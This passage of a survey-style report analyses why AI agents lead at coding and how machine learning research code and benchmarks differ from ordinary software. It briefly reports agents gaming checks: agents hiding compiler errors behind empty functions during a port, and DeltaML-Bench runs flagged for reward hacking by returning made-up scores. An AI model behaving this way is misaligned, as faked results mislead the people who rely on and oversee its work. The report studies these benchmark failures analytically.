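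Ritchie and colleagues conclude that long tasks in any field may teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work. If so, part of what makes an agent good at coding is a general skill that it could also learn in other fields. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and one training run, on a benchmark in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. The team compared the model only before and after both training stages, so some of the better habits may come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from office work. One count is also inconsistent, since the paper lists 12 held-out office tasks that only the trained model passed, but 27.5% of 40 tasks is 11. The team did not train a second copy on an equal amount of software work, which would probably have improved its coding more.

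### Whether automation follows verifiability

These cases suggest that automatic checking matters most, provided the model already knows a good deal of ordinary code. In 2025, the AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy made more general forms of this argument. Wei's "verifier's rule" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five helpful properties: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas ordinary software automates what people can specify. For training, he wanted an environment that developers can reset and that allows many attempts and rewards them automatically.

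Unit tests satisfy the first three of Wei's properties well and the other two less well, because they give the wrong result for some patches and don't rank the ones that fail. Proof checkers are more accurate, which fits language models' progress in mathematics.

The rule is about training, so Haiku's failure at Brainfuck is not a clear counterexample. Haiku had an interpreter and could test everything, but there is no sign that anybody trained it to write Brainfuck. Translation is a better counterexample. Models were already good at translation before developers trained them with automatic rewards, because they had learned from texts that exist in several languages. Plentiful examples of problem and solution side by side can therefore make up for the lack of a verifier, at least up to a point.

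Another weakness of the thesis is that people can make a task more verifiable by working out in advance what a good result must contain. The sudo L7 benchmark does this for engineering judgement, with 1,287 written criteria that a model applies. Heiner and colleagues found that model graders agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86% of individual verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. But an attempt has to meet about six essential criteria per task, and if disagreements were independent, two engineers would agree on all six only about 40% of the time. Such a check is usable, but it is much noisier than a test suite, which normally gives the same answer every time.

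### Investment as a rival cause

Perhaps coding leads mainly because AI companies put the most money and attention into it. Their own staff are programmers who use the product all day, notice its faults and can fix them. When Sumner's agents hid compiler errors behind empty functions during the port of Bun, he noticed and changed their instructions. A company with few practising lawyers or accountants gets much less of this correction in law or accounting. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes agent training data as concentrated on software engineering, which also fits this explanation.

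But the other causes partly explain the investment, because the same money buys more in coding. Yang and colleagues could make bug-fixing tasks for a few cents each, since public projects already came with code and tests. People had to write Surge AI's 363 office tasks and their graders, and Ritchie and colleagues call such data costly. Companies would have good reason to start with code even if every field were equally profitable. Mathematics is weak evidence against investment as the main cause. It has far fewer paying customers than programming, but AI companies value mathematical results as a demonstration of what their models can do.

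Researchers could separate the two explanations by training three copies of one model with equal budgets, one on software, one on automatically checkable office work and one on office work that only people can judge. If investment matters more, the three copies should improve by similar amounts. If checking matters more, the third should improve less.

Software engineering is a rough version of this test, because some of its tasks have an automatic check and others don't, while the companies, staff and tools are the same. GPT-6 Astra did far better on DeepSWE, where tests decide the result, than on sudo L7, where many of the essential criteria are about something other than working code. This supports verifiability as the explanation, although Surge AI chose sudo L7 tasks that a frontier model had failed, which may explain part of the gap. The lag may not last, since Claude Fable 5.2's pass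 rate on sudo L7 was 20 points higher than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic has not published enough about its training to show whether that gain came from better checks, more money or more examples.

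## How machine learning research code differs from ordinary software

If automatic checking is the main reason for the lead in coding, that lead should extend to machine learning research only as far as a machine can check the researchers' code. The other properties, such as public code and text-based tools, seem to carry over more easily. But machine learning work covers several activities, and a machine can check some much better than others.

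### Four activities

| Activity | What someone starts with | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software engineering | A description of what a program should do | The program does it |
| Machine learning engineering on a fixed task | A dataset and a way of scoring | A higher score on new examples |
| Machine learning research engineering | An idea to test | An experiment whose result people can trust |
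| Research judgement | An open question | A worthwhile experiment and a sound conclusion |

A program that names a dog's breed from a photo can involve four kinds of work. Building the page where people upload the photo is ordinary software engineering. Training the most accurate model on a given set of labelled photos is machine learning engineering on a fixed task, as in most Kaggle competitions. Finding out whether a new way of cropping photos improves such models is research engineering. The researcher has to write the new method, test the old one just as thoroughly and keep everything else the same. Research judgement means deciding whether testing the new method is worth a week of computing, and later whether a gain on dogs is likely to hold for other pictures.

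Some jobs are harder to classify. One is writing a GPU kernel, which is a function that runs on a graphics chip, such as a fast matrix multiplication. Most kernels are written for machine learning, but writing one is usually ordinary software engineering, because the programmer can check its output against a slow, simple version and measure its speed. The check has to allow small differences, since chips round numbers and add them in different orders. The work becomes research engineering if the kernel deliberately uses less precise numbers and the question is whether models still train well with it.

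A data loader reads training examples, such as labeled photos, from disk, shuffles them and passes them to the model in batches. A unit test can check that every example appears once. But if the loader shuffles the photos separately from their labels, that test still passes, and the damage appears only in what the model learns. Machine learning research code therefore differs from ordinary software more in how someone finds out whether it is right than in its subject.

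Experienced engineers also disagree about where the boundaries lie. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied the work of keeping machine learning systems running in production. Two annotators judged each of 25 SWE-bench patches that software had flagged as this kind of work, and both agreed with the flag for only 12.

One benchmark shows that machine learning work can have tests and still be hard. It contains 212 tasks from 31 public machine learning projects, such as making a program reject malformed input or calculate a feature the same way in training and in use. Each task has fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. The best of six agents, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 68.7% of the tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks. Most of its failures were programs that ran but missed part of the request. A pipeline that uses a language model made the tasks and tests,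 so they may differ from what companies ask for. Stronger models have also appeared since.

Much of the work on machine learning software involves the same steps as maintaining any other software. In *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) read 100 closed issues from TensorFlow, scikit-learn, MLflow and AutoGPT and labelled what the developers did. They counted 947 ordinary activities, such as reproducing a bug or reviewing a patch, and 41 that were specific to machine learning, such as retraining a model. But these projects are widely used libraries and tools, and their code is much closer to ordinary software than a researcher's experiment code is.

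### No expected output

A sorting function has one right answer for every list, but a researcher who tries a new cropping method on a dog classifier doesn't know how accurate it will be until it is trained. If it scores 81%, the method may be poor, or the method may be good and the code may contain a bug. Someone repeating a published experiment can compare the result with the published number, but a new method has none.

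Researchers can catch many mistakes with two checks that run in seconds. An untrained classifier that chooses among ten equally common breeds should have a cross-entropy of about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because it is only guessing. It should also be able to memorise a handful of photos when trained on them. But a program that accidentally trains on only every fourth photo would pass both checks and produce a somewhat worse model.

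Even the libraries that researchers build on are hard to test for silent bugs. Developers can run the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results, but *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that this finds only numerical differences. It concludes that no universal rule can catch every silent bug in these libraries.

### Silent bugs

A silent bug makes a program's result wrong, but the program still runs and its visible numbers look plausible. The Python run in which an agent skipped blank prices but still counted them is an ordinary example. Machine learning code is especially prone to such bugs because training can partly make up for a mistake, so a model with a faulty component often still learns, but less well.

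A common error in machine learning code is a single misplaced line that causes no crash or warning. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, some model components behave differently in training mode and evaluation mode. Batch normalisation, for example, keeps running averages for rescaling signals inside the network and updates them only in training mode. A typical program makes many passes through the training data, called epochs, and switches to evaluation mode after each one to measure progress. If the call to `model.train()` is before the loop instead of inside it, the model stays in evaluation mode after the first measurement. In a 45-epoch program for recognising dog breeds, this mistake would freeze the averages for 44 epochs.

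A model's score doesn't reliably reveal silent bugs. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), which studied 77 of them in Keras and TensorFlow, notes that accuracy also changes for legitimate reasons, such as different preprocessing or components that work differently during training and testing. A bug is therefore only one of several possible explanations for a disappointing score.

Agents also struggle to find unreported bugs in ordinary software. In *PROBE* (2026), agents that were simply asked to audit a whole repository found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. With a harness built for the job, the best of ten models found 20.8%, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of these bugs. Many of the remaining reports described real bugs too. SWE-bench tasks don't require this search, because a user has already noticed the fault and described it. A research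 program may have only one user, who has no reason to look for a fault if the result seems plausible.

### Random variation between runs

Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models and usually different scores.

Changing only the random seed can change a model's measured performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, a standard statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, criticised the common practice in computer vision of reporting a single run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) cites his finding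 that some seeds differ by 1.3% in test accuracy in a standard image-recognition set-up. Published improvements are often smaller than that, and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that such variation can change the ranking of models.

Suppose that the new cropping method really does raise accuracy by 0.5 points, and that the scores of both methods vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With *n* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

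SE = σ · √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation. With one run each, it is 0.71 points, and the better method would score lower than the old one about 24% of the time. A method with no effect would also appear to gain at least 0.5 points in 24% of such comparisons. With eight runs each, the standard error is 0.5 × √(2/8) = 0.25 points, so the expected gain equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

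Eight runs per method are really a minimum. The measured gain will itself vary around 0.5, so it will fall below the threshold in about half of all such experiments. To detect the gain 90% of the time, the researcher needs

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

runs of each method, where Δ is the true gain, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 1.28 corresponds to the 90%. Here σ/Δ is 1, which gives 21 runs per method and 42 altogether.

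Even a statistically significant improvement can be false. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two reinforcement learning algorithms, each run five times on a simulated running task. The first appeared better, and two statistical tests agreed (one gave p = 0.031), but the algorithms actually performed equally well. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons between equal methods appears significant. A researcher who tries 20 useless ideas has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement. Agents that can try hundreds of ideas overnight make this problem worse unless someone corrects for the number of attempts.

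Language model results also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training sets because accuracy did not improve. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect they had been trying to explain. By the formula above, they needed about 11 runs per version to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, and they could not do that many. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but they were enough to undermine the earlier comparisons. The team's other findings, such as which language the models reasoned in, hardly depended on the seed.

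Developers face the same problem when they fix bugs in machine learning software. Adnan and colleagues describe a TensorFlow issue in which the developers could not tell whether a patch had improved accuracy, because repeated attempts to reproduce the problem gave inconsistent results. In several issues, developers ran the code with different seeds and compared the results statistically. SWE-bench's tests either pass or fail, so they cannot record that a patch is probably an improvement.

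### The cost of feedback

If one training run of the dog classifier takes two hours on one chip, eight runs of each of the two methods take 32 chip-hours. A ten-second test could run 11,520 times in 32 hours. The researcher can shorten the wait by using 16 chips at once, but the runs still use 32 chip-hours.

The compute needed grows quickly with the size of the experiment. Training DeepSWE-Preview took six days on 64 H100 chips. Comparing two versions of that training with eight runs each would take 96 days on the same chips. Few teams would use that much compute for one comparison, so they usually compare single runs, rely on differences too large to be chance, or test their ideas on smaller models. Small experiments can mislead, however. Adnan and colleagues found issues in which a fix that worked at small scale made predictions worse on larger datasets or on several machines.

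Slow feedback also increases the compute needed for reinforcement learning. If the reward depended on training a model for two hours, calculating the rewards for each group of eight attempts would take 16 hours of training.

Noise also distorts the reward. Eight equally good attempts at improving a classifier get different scores by chance, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, it favours the lucky attempts as strongly as if they had been better. Averaging several training runs per attempt reduces the problem but multiplies the compute required.

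### Loose goals, short-lived code and private methods

A bug report describes how the software should behave, even if it leaves out some details, while a research request may be "find out whether this helps". Whoever carries it out has to choose a dataset, a baseline and how much effort to spend tuning each method. Most of these choices affect the answer, but none makes a test fail. Tuning the new method carefully while leaving the baseline at its default settings is a common way to get an improvement that later disappears.

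Fixing a machine learning problem may also require changes outside the main code. In Adnan and colleagues' sample, developers resolved 83% of the issues unrelated to machine learning by changing only the main code. Of the 64 machine learning issues, 28 required changes to something else, such as the data, a prompt or the software environment. One AutoGPT issue, for example, ended with a redesigned prompt. An agent that treats every problem as a fault in a Python file would miss such solutions.

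Researchers also throw away much of their code. A script for one experiment may run for a week and never be used again, so a thorough test suite is seldom worth writing. Nobody has to maintain the script for years, and maintainers' objections to style matter less. But such code also usually lacks the tests and the record of reviewed changes that made open-source projects so useful for training models. SWE-smith's way of making tasks would not work on a folder of experiments without tests, so developers have to find another training signal.

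A new method has no public examples. This is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of Brainfuck code, since most new methods modify familiar ones in Python, and agents can reuse much of what they know. The training systems of large AI companies may be a greater obstacle, because they can contain unusual hardware arrangements, internal libraries and conventions that a model has not encountered in pretraining. A company can let an agent read this code and can train its models on it, but outsiders cannot measure how much that helps.

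### BuggyMLE

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents repair machine learning code when a score replaces the unit tests. It starts from the 22 Kaggle competitions in the small version of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions. MLE-bench supplies only data and a grading script, so the team, most of them at Google, first built a working repository for each competition. An agent then planted bugs in each repository, anywhere from the data loading to the final predictions file.

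Software checked that the planted changes did damage. The altered program had to crash, or its score had to drop by more than three times the standard deviation between runs, or by at least 10% where nobody had measured that variation. The team then applied each change to the clean code by itself to separate the harmful changes from the harmless ones. This produced four versions of every repository, with one, five, ten, and between 23 and 60 bugs. The repositories for the last group are also about twice as large.

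An agent gets a terminal, the faulty repository and the score that the clean code achieved. A repair counts as full only if the agent's version recovers at least 99% of that score and still uses the parts of the program that contained the bugs. A model given the locations of the bugs must also confirm that the agent fixed all of them. For five of the 14 models tested, the table shows the share of the 22 repositories that each fully repaired.

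| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on similar tasks | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% |

Much of the fall from 95% to 9% comes from the scoring, because an agent that misses a single bug fails the whole task. With ten bugs per repository, Opus 5.5 fixed 80.9% of them. If it fixed each one independently at that rate, it would fix all ten only 12% of the time, close to the 13.6% in the table. Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3% of the bugs in the hardest group but did not complete a single repository. Bugs also get harder to fix when there are more of them, since the share that Opus 5.5 fixed fell from 95.5% to 54.9%.

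Each model also had only one attempt at each repository, and one repository counts for 4.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues say that their trained model outperformed Opus 5.5 on the repositories with ten bugs, where it repaired four and Opus repaired three. The study included no OpenAI models.

The score was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered the clean score on 64% of the repositories but fully repaired only 14%. Strong models often made up for the remaining bugs by improving the program elsewhere. This may be enough in a competition, but it could ruin a research experiment, where the point is to learn why the score changed.

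Wu and colleagues also compared visible bugs, which lower the validation score, with silent bugs, which damage only the final predictions. The validation score is calculated during development on examples kept out of training, while the test score comes from further examples that only the final grader uses. One silent bug shifted the numbering of the labels by one. The validation score stayed at 0.953, but the test score fell to 0.017. All ten models whose repairs the team examined bug by bug fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones.

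Another silent bug added random noise to the final predictions of a program that detects insults in online comments. The untrained Qwen model treated the gap between its validation score of 0.804 and the expected 0.809 as the bug and spent 43 turns adjusting settings. It never opened the file that added the noise. The trained version read that file, removed the noise by its sixth turn and finished in 12.

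This definition of "silent" is narrower than the usual one. An agent in BuggyMLE knows the clean code's score, so it can see that a bug has lowered the validation score. A researcher testing a new method has no such number, so many of the bugs that Wu and colleagues call visible would go unnoticed in real research. For example, the researcher could easily mistake the effect of the misplaced `model.train()`, one of the planted bugs, for the limit of the method.

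The planted bugs are fairly realistic, though some are less so than others. A machine learning practitioner judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible, while a model rated a few of the original set as outright sabotage. The more realistic bugs were harder to fix. The team checked Claude Sonnet 5's repairs for leftover planted lines and found that the model had completely removed 16% of the most realistic bugs and 27 to 28% of the others. Agents may therefore do worse on real mistakes than they did on the planted bugs overall.

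### The complexity index

To compare these tasks with ordinary programming, Wu and colleagues constructed a Code Complexity Index from the structure of the code alone. It combines ten measurements in three groups: the size of the repository, the dependencies between its files, and the size of the change needed to solve the task. For each benchmark, the team took the median of every measurement, put the measurements on a common scale and averaged them within each group. Then it fitted

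log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁·R + β₂·D + β₃·P

where π is a model's success rate on a benchmark, and R, D and P are the scores for repository, dependencies and patch. The index is the weighted sum of R, D and P with its sign reversed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. SWE-bench Verified is at 0, with an average success rate of 71%. ProgramBench, in which models rebuild whole programs, is at 1, with a success rate of about zero.

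The index, fitted to eight public coding benchmarks, accounts for 95.1% of the variation in their average success rates. When Wu and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its success rate from the other seven, the average error was 4.8 percentage points. Patch size matters most, and accounts for 75.6% of the variation by itself. The team then calculated the index for their own tasks, which they had not used in the fit, and success rates followed roughly the same line. In a separate experiment on 200 other repositories, four of the six models did better than the line predicted and two did worse.

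This is the best evidence that repairing machine learning code is like repairing other code. The index does not account for whether a program trains a model. If programs that do were much harder to repair for reasons specific to machine learning, agents should have fallen clearly below the line, and most did not.

But eight benchmarks are few for a formula with four fitted numbers, and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides code structure. Oddly, the formula also predicts that larger repositories are easier for a given patch size and set of dependencies. Wu and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which combine large repositories with small patches. If so, the pattern may not hold for other benchmarks. They also conclude that code structure, rather than which model is tested, drives a benchmark's difficulty. This can't be right over time, because the code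 in SWE-bench Verified stayed the same while the best scores rose to near the ceiling.

Agreement with the line is also less informative than it looks. Planting more bugs makes the required patch larger, which raises the index, and gives the agent more chances to miss one, which lowers the success rate. Almost any kind of program would therefore show a falling line. The index also leaves out whether a bug is silent or visible, which seems to be the property that matters most for research. A silent bug and a visible one get the same index if their repairs are the same size, although the agents could fix one much more often than the other.

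### How the benchmark makes the work more like programming

BuggyMLE removes most of the differences between research code and ordinary software. The clean code's known score serves as the expected output. BuggyMLE plants bugs only in repositories that run quickly and have scores that are stable from run to run and respond to code changes, so slow feedback and noise largely disappear. The goal is also definite, because the agent has to restore code that worked. Under these conditions, agents did well on single bugs, but they did worse when a bug's effect on the score was harder to see.

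The results therefore suggest that the lead in coding carries over to machine learning code when someone has already built a good check. They are much weaker evidence about research engineering, where building the check is part of the job. An agent could build some checks itself, for example by planting a known effect in the data to see whether the program finds it, or by running the old method first to learn how much scores vary. But it would have to realise that a check was needed, and none of the BuggyMLE tasks tests this.

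Another way to compare the two kinds of work is to train a model on the planted bugs and test it on ordinary code. Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, to imitate 3,135 successful repairs by other models, then used GRPO on progressively harder tasks, with groups of eight attempts. In the later stages, half the reward came from the recovered score and half from the share of bugs that a judge considered fixed. The model's success rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 ordinary bug reports, and from 69.3% to 71.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems.

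Practice on machine learning bugs helped the model fix ordinary ones, as we would expect if both draw on the same skills of searching a repository, making small edits and checking them. But the gain depended on the training recipe. The model got worse on SWE-bench Lite after the imitation stage alone (18.3%) and after training on only easy tasks (17.0%) or only hard ones (22.0%). The paper reports one training run for each recipe, so its confidence intervals cover the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, that variation was about as large as the gain on SWE-bench Lite.

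The same model did not clearly improve at building machine learning solutions from scratch. The table shows its average percentile on the Kaggle leaderboards when it had to produce solutions in each of three forms.

| Form of the solution | Before training | After training | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script written without tools | 16.4 | 17.9 | 61.2 |
| Single file, with tools | 23.8 | 17.7 | 73.9 |
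| Whole repository, with tools | 20.0 | 22.1 | 72.0 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Skill at repairing machine learning code carried over more clearly to repairing ordinary code than to writing machine learning code. Whether someone has already decided what the program should do may therefore matter more than whether the program trains a model. Wu and colleagues suggest rewarding a model directly for its position on the leaderboard. Each reward would then require training a model, which would add the cost and random variation they had avoided through their choice of repositories.

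## How well agents do machine learning engineering

Benchmarks of machine learning engineering differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. In the simplest ones, the agent gets a dataset and a metric to improve. In others, it has to improve on a published paper or choose its own data and method for training a model. Agents now do well on the simplest benchmarks. Their scores on the others are lower but have risen quickly, and part of the gap comes from differences in task length and scoring.

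### Raising a given number

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent receives a competition's description and data, trains models of its choice and submits predictions. Grading software compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the score clears the threshold. *Praxist* (2026) lists 22 of the competitions as low complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a person could solve a low-complexity task in under two hours, a medium one in two to ten, and a high one in more than ten.

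*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines published results for the full set with its own. The last column of this selection shows the share of tasks on which each system won any medal.

| System | Model | Chip and time limit | Medals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | A100, 12 hours | 29.3% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A800, 24 hours | 43.6% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | A100, 24 hours | 56.0% |
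| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | A100, 24 hours | 63.1% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Same | A100, 48 hours | 76.0% |

Better models explain only some of this progress. A version of MARS with the same model and two faster chips reached 62.7%, and Pro² Agent used a lightweight model for all the programming. Pro² Agent's two results each come from a single run and differ by four tasks, so the benefit of the extra 24 hours may be partly due to chance.

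Repeated attempts add few medals. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals on an average of 70.2% of tasks per run and on 72.0% at least once in three runs, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. It had won medals on 35 of the 75 tasks within four hours and on 54 by the end.

The difficulty of winning a medal also varies widely between competitions. In a set of 17 tasks described in *MLE-World* (2026), 12 never produced a gold, while one with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all golds. Only 50 teams had entered the competition on detecting insults, so fifth place was enough for a gold. In four other competitions, a gold required beating about 99% of entries or matching the best score. One method in the paper won golds 9.8 percentage points more often than another, but its average leaderboard percentile was 4.4 points lower.

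The human baseline is also weaker than it seems, because the people on the leaderboard had only the methods that existed during the competition, whereas Pro² Agent searches the web for current ones before it starts. Many solutions to old competitions are also public, and StarCoder2's training data included Kaggle notebooks. MLE-bench therefore has the same contamination problem as SWE-bench. Strong results on it show that agents can build a good model for a familiar kind of problem, but they are weaker evidence that agents can do so for unfamiliar ones.

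WeirdML is harder to solve from memory because its 17 small problems use odd datasets. In one, each example is a cloud of 512 points, some of which trace one of five shapes while the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to identify the shape. The program must train and predict within two minutes on one graphics chip, and the model can submit five times and keep its best score. The short runs and repeated submissions remove much of the slow feedback that makes research code difficult. Nobody has timed people on the full set, so there is no measured human baseline.

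### RE-Bench and METR's time horizons

RE-Bench allows a more direct comparison with software, because METR includes its seven research engineering problems in the suite it uses to measure time horizons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's run logs, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and GPT-5 38%. With about six runs per task, Opus 4.6 failed about once in total.

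The horizons allow a rough test of whether machine learning is harder for models than METR's other tasks. Suppose each RE-Bench problem counts as an eight-hour task, and every model's odds of success fall with task length at the rate calculated earlier for GPT-5. The table compares the success rates predicted from these assumptions with the actual ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted for an eight-hour task | RE-Bench runs passed |
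| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 31% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 40% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 58% | 97% |

All three models did better on RE-Bench than their horizons predict. They should have done worse if machine learning were a special weakness. GPT-5's margin is small enough to be due to chance, and Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain that the prediction could be as high as 85%. But METR fitted the horizons partly to these same runs, which would tend to hide a difference between RE-Bench and the other tasks.

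The pass mark is a more serious weakness in the comparison. An agent's result on a RE-Bench problem is a number, such as how fast its code runs, and METR has to decide which number counts as success. The Stanford page doesn't give this pass mark. If it is below what an expert achieves in eight hours, an expert could pass in less time, and the agents' high pass rates are less surprising. A pass mark can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in pass rate. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of its runs, less than the older GPT-5, possibly because its usual score is just below the pass mark.

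In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains another model, and the result is measured by the speed-up, with no pass mark. Anthropic reports that the best result rose from a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Speed is easy to measure, and a program can check that the faster code still does the same thing. But the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so the latest result is weak evidence of how much a model could speed up code that experts have already tuned.

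### Beating published results

Researchers usually start from someone else's code and try to improve on it. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) turns 48 recent papers into tasks of this kind, nearly half of them in computer vision. The agent receives the paper, its code, its data and the published score, and can use one H100 chip. A run succeeds if it beats the published score by any amount.

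The study compared two harnesses. The simpler one, adapted from METR's, works through the task step by step, without branching. The other keeps a tree of solutions, explores several branches and goes back to an earlier solution when a branch fails. Each agent had 24 hours per task, split into either four six-hour runs or two 12-hour runs.

| Model and harness | Successful six-hour runs | Successful 12-hour runs |
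| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, tree | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5, plain | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, tree | 33.9% | 49.0% |

GPT-5 did worse than the other model in the plain harness but better in the tree harness. Its successes were also concentrated on certain tasks. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 62.5% of tasks, whereas its 33.9% success rate per attempt would have produced 81% if every task were equally hard. The gains were even more concentrated, with the five best tasks accounting for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model, harness and time limit.

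Because any gain counts as a success, an agent that reran the paper's code unchanged would sometimes succeed by luck. But luck can't explain most of the successes, because agents using the plain harness would then have done much better. Many agents apparently couldn't even match the published result.

With the plain harness, the audit flagged between 9.4% and 47.9% of runs for reward hacking, such as returning a made-up score instead of training a model. It flagged none with the tree harness. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of the harness made the difference or how often their audit was wrong. The two models they tested date from 2025, so current models would probably achieve much higher success rates.

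AIRS-Bench removes the starting code. It consists of machine learning tasks from published papers, and the agent has 24 hours on one H200 chip to write a program that comes as close as possible to the best published result. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, describe how it puts different tasks on one scale:

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s_opt|

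Here *s* is the agent's score, s_min the worst score of any agent, s_sota the best published score and s_opt a perfect score. If the worst agent classifies 50% of images correctly, the best published method 95% and the agent being scored 90%, that agent gets 0.70, because it still makes twice as many errors as the published method. On a linear scale it would get 0.89. The logarithm gives more credit for the last few points, which are usually the hardest to gain.

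Foster and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, ten times on each of 20 tasks, and its average score was 0.684. They then had the agent propose 15 changes at each step and tried different ways of choosing which one to run. When a model picked the change by reading the code and earlier results, the average rose to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments first, the average reached 0.729, and the agent matched its original 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

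To find out how much better choices could help, they also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time. This raised the average only to 0.748, so picking the best next step from the agent's own ideas could close only about a fifth of the gap to the published results. The rest would have to come from better ideas, better code or choosing ideas for their long-term results. The guided agents still beat the best published result on two tasks, and a stronger model might well do better across the tasks.

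*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) moves further from Kaggle, with eight basic research problems such as learning from very few examples or protecting the privacy of training data. The agent starts from a well-known method that trains in under two hours and tries to improve it. Its score is its best test-set result from any round, which favours agents that try many things. If an agent made 20 equally good attempts, the best would score almost two standard deviations above the average by chance alone. Zou and colleagues found that agents that explored more varied ideas scored higher, and this effect may explain part of their advantage.

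### Training a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more decisions to the agent. The agent receives a pretrained language model with no further training, and has ten hours on an H100 chip, with internet access, to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. It has to find or create the training data, choose a method and hand in a trained model. The benchmark pairs each of four small base models with each test, which makes 28 combinations. Agents may not train on the test questions or swap in a different model. If a judge model finds that an agent did either, the run gets the untrained model's score.

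In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make the 4-billion-weight model Gemma 3 better at writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public set of coding examples, filtered out any that contained the names of functions in the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, training was only 38% complete and needed nine more hours, and it timed out. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples. The first evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. After the agent fixed this, the model solved 28.7% of the problems. A last training run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%, after nine hours and 20 minutes.

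The failed run used more than half the time. The agent could have avoided it by first training for a few minutes, which would have shown that the job needed about 15 hours. The code worked, so there was no error message, and the agent had to notice for itself that the plan didn't fit the time available.

The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. The weight of each test is

w = 1 / (s_official − s_base)

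where s_official is the average score of the versions that the models' developers trained for general use, and s_base is that of the untrained models. Function calling, in which a model writes a structured request to another program, has a gap of 83.5 points, while AIME, a mathematics competition, has one of 27.5. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much. With these weights, the overall score also shows what share of the official improvement an agent achieved on average across the tests. The untrained models score 7.5 and the official ones 51.1, so an agent that scores 29.3 has achieved half of it. The table adds this share to the scores that Rank and colleagues published in March and the newer ones that Chen and colleagues list.

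| Agent's model | Score | Share of the official improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
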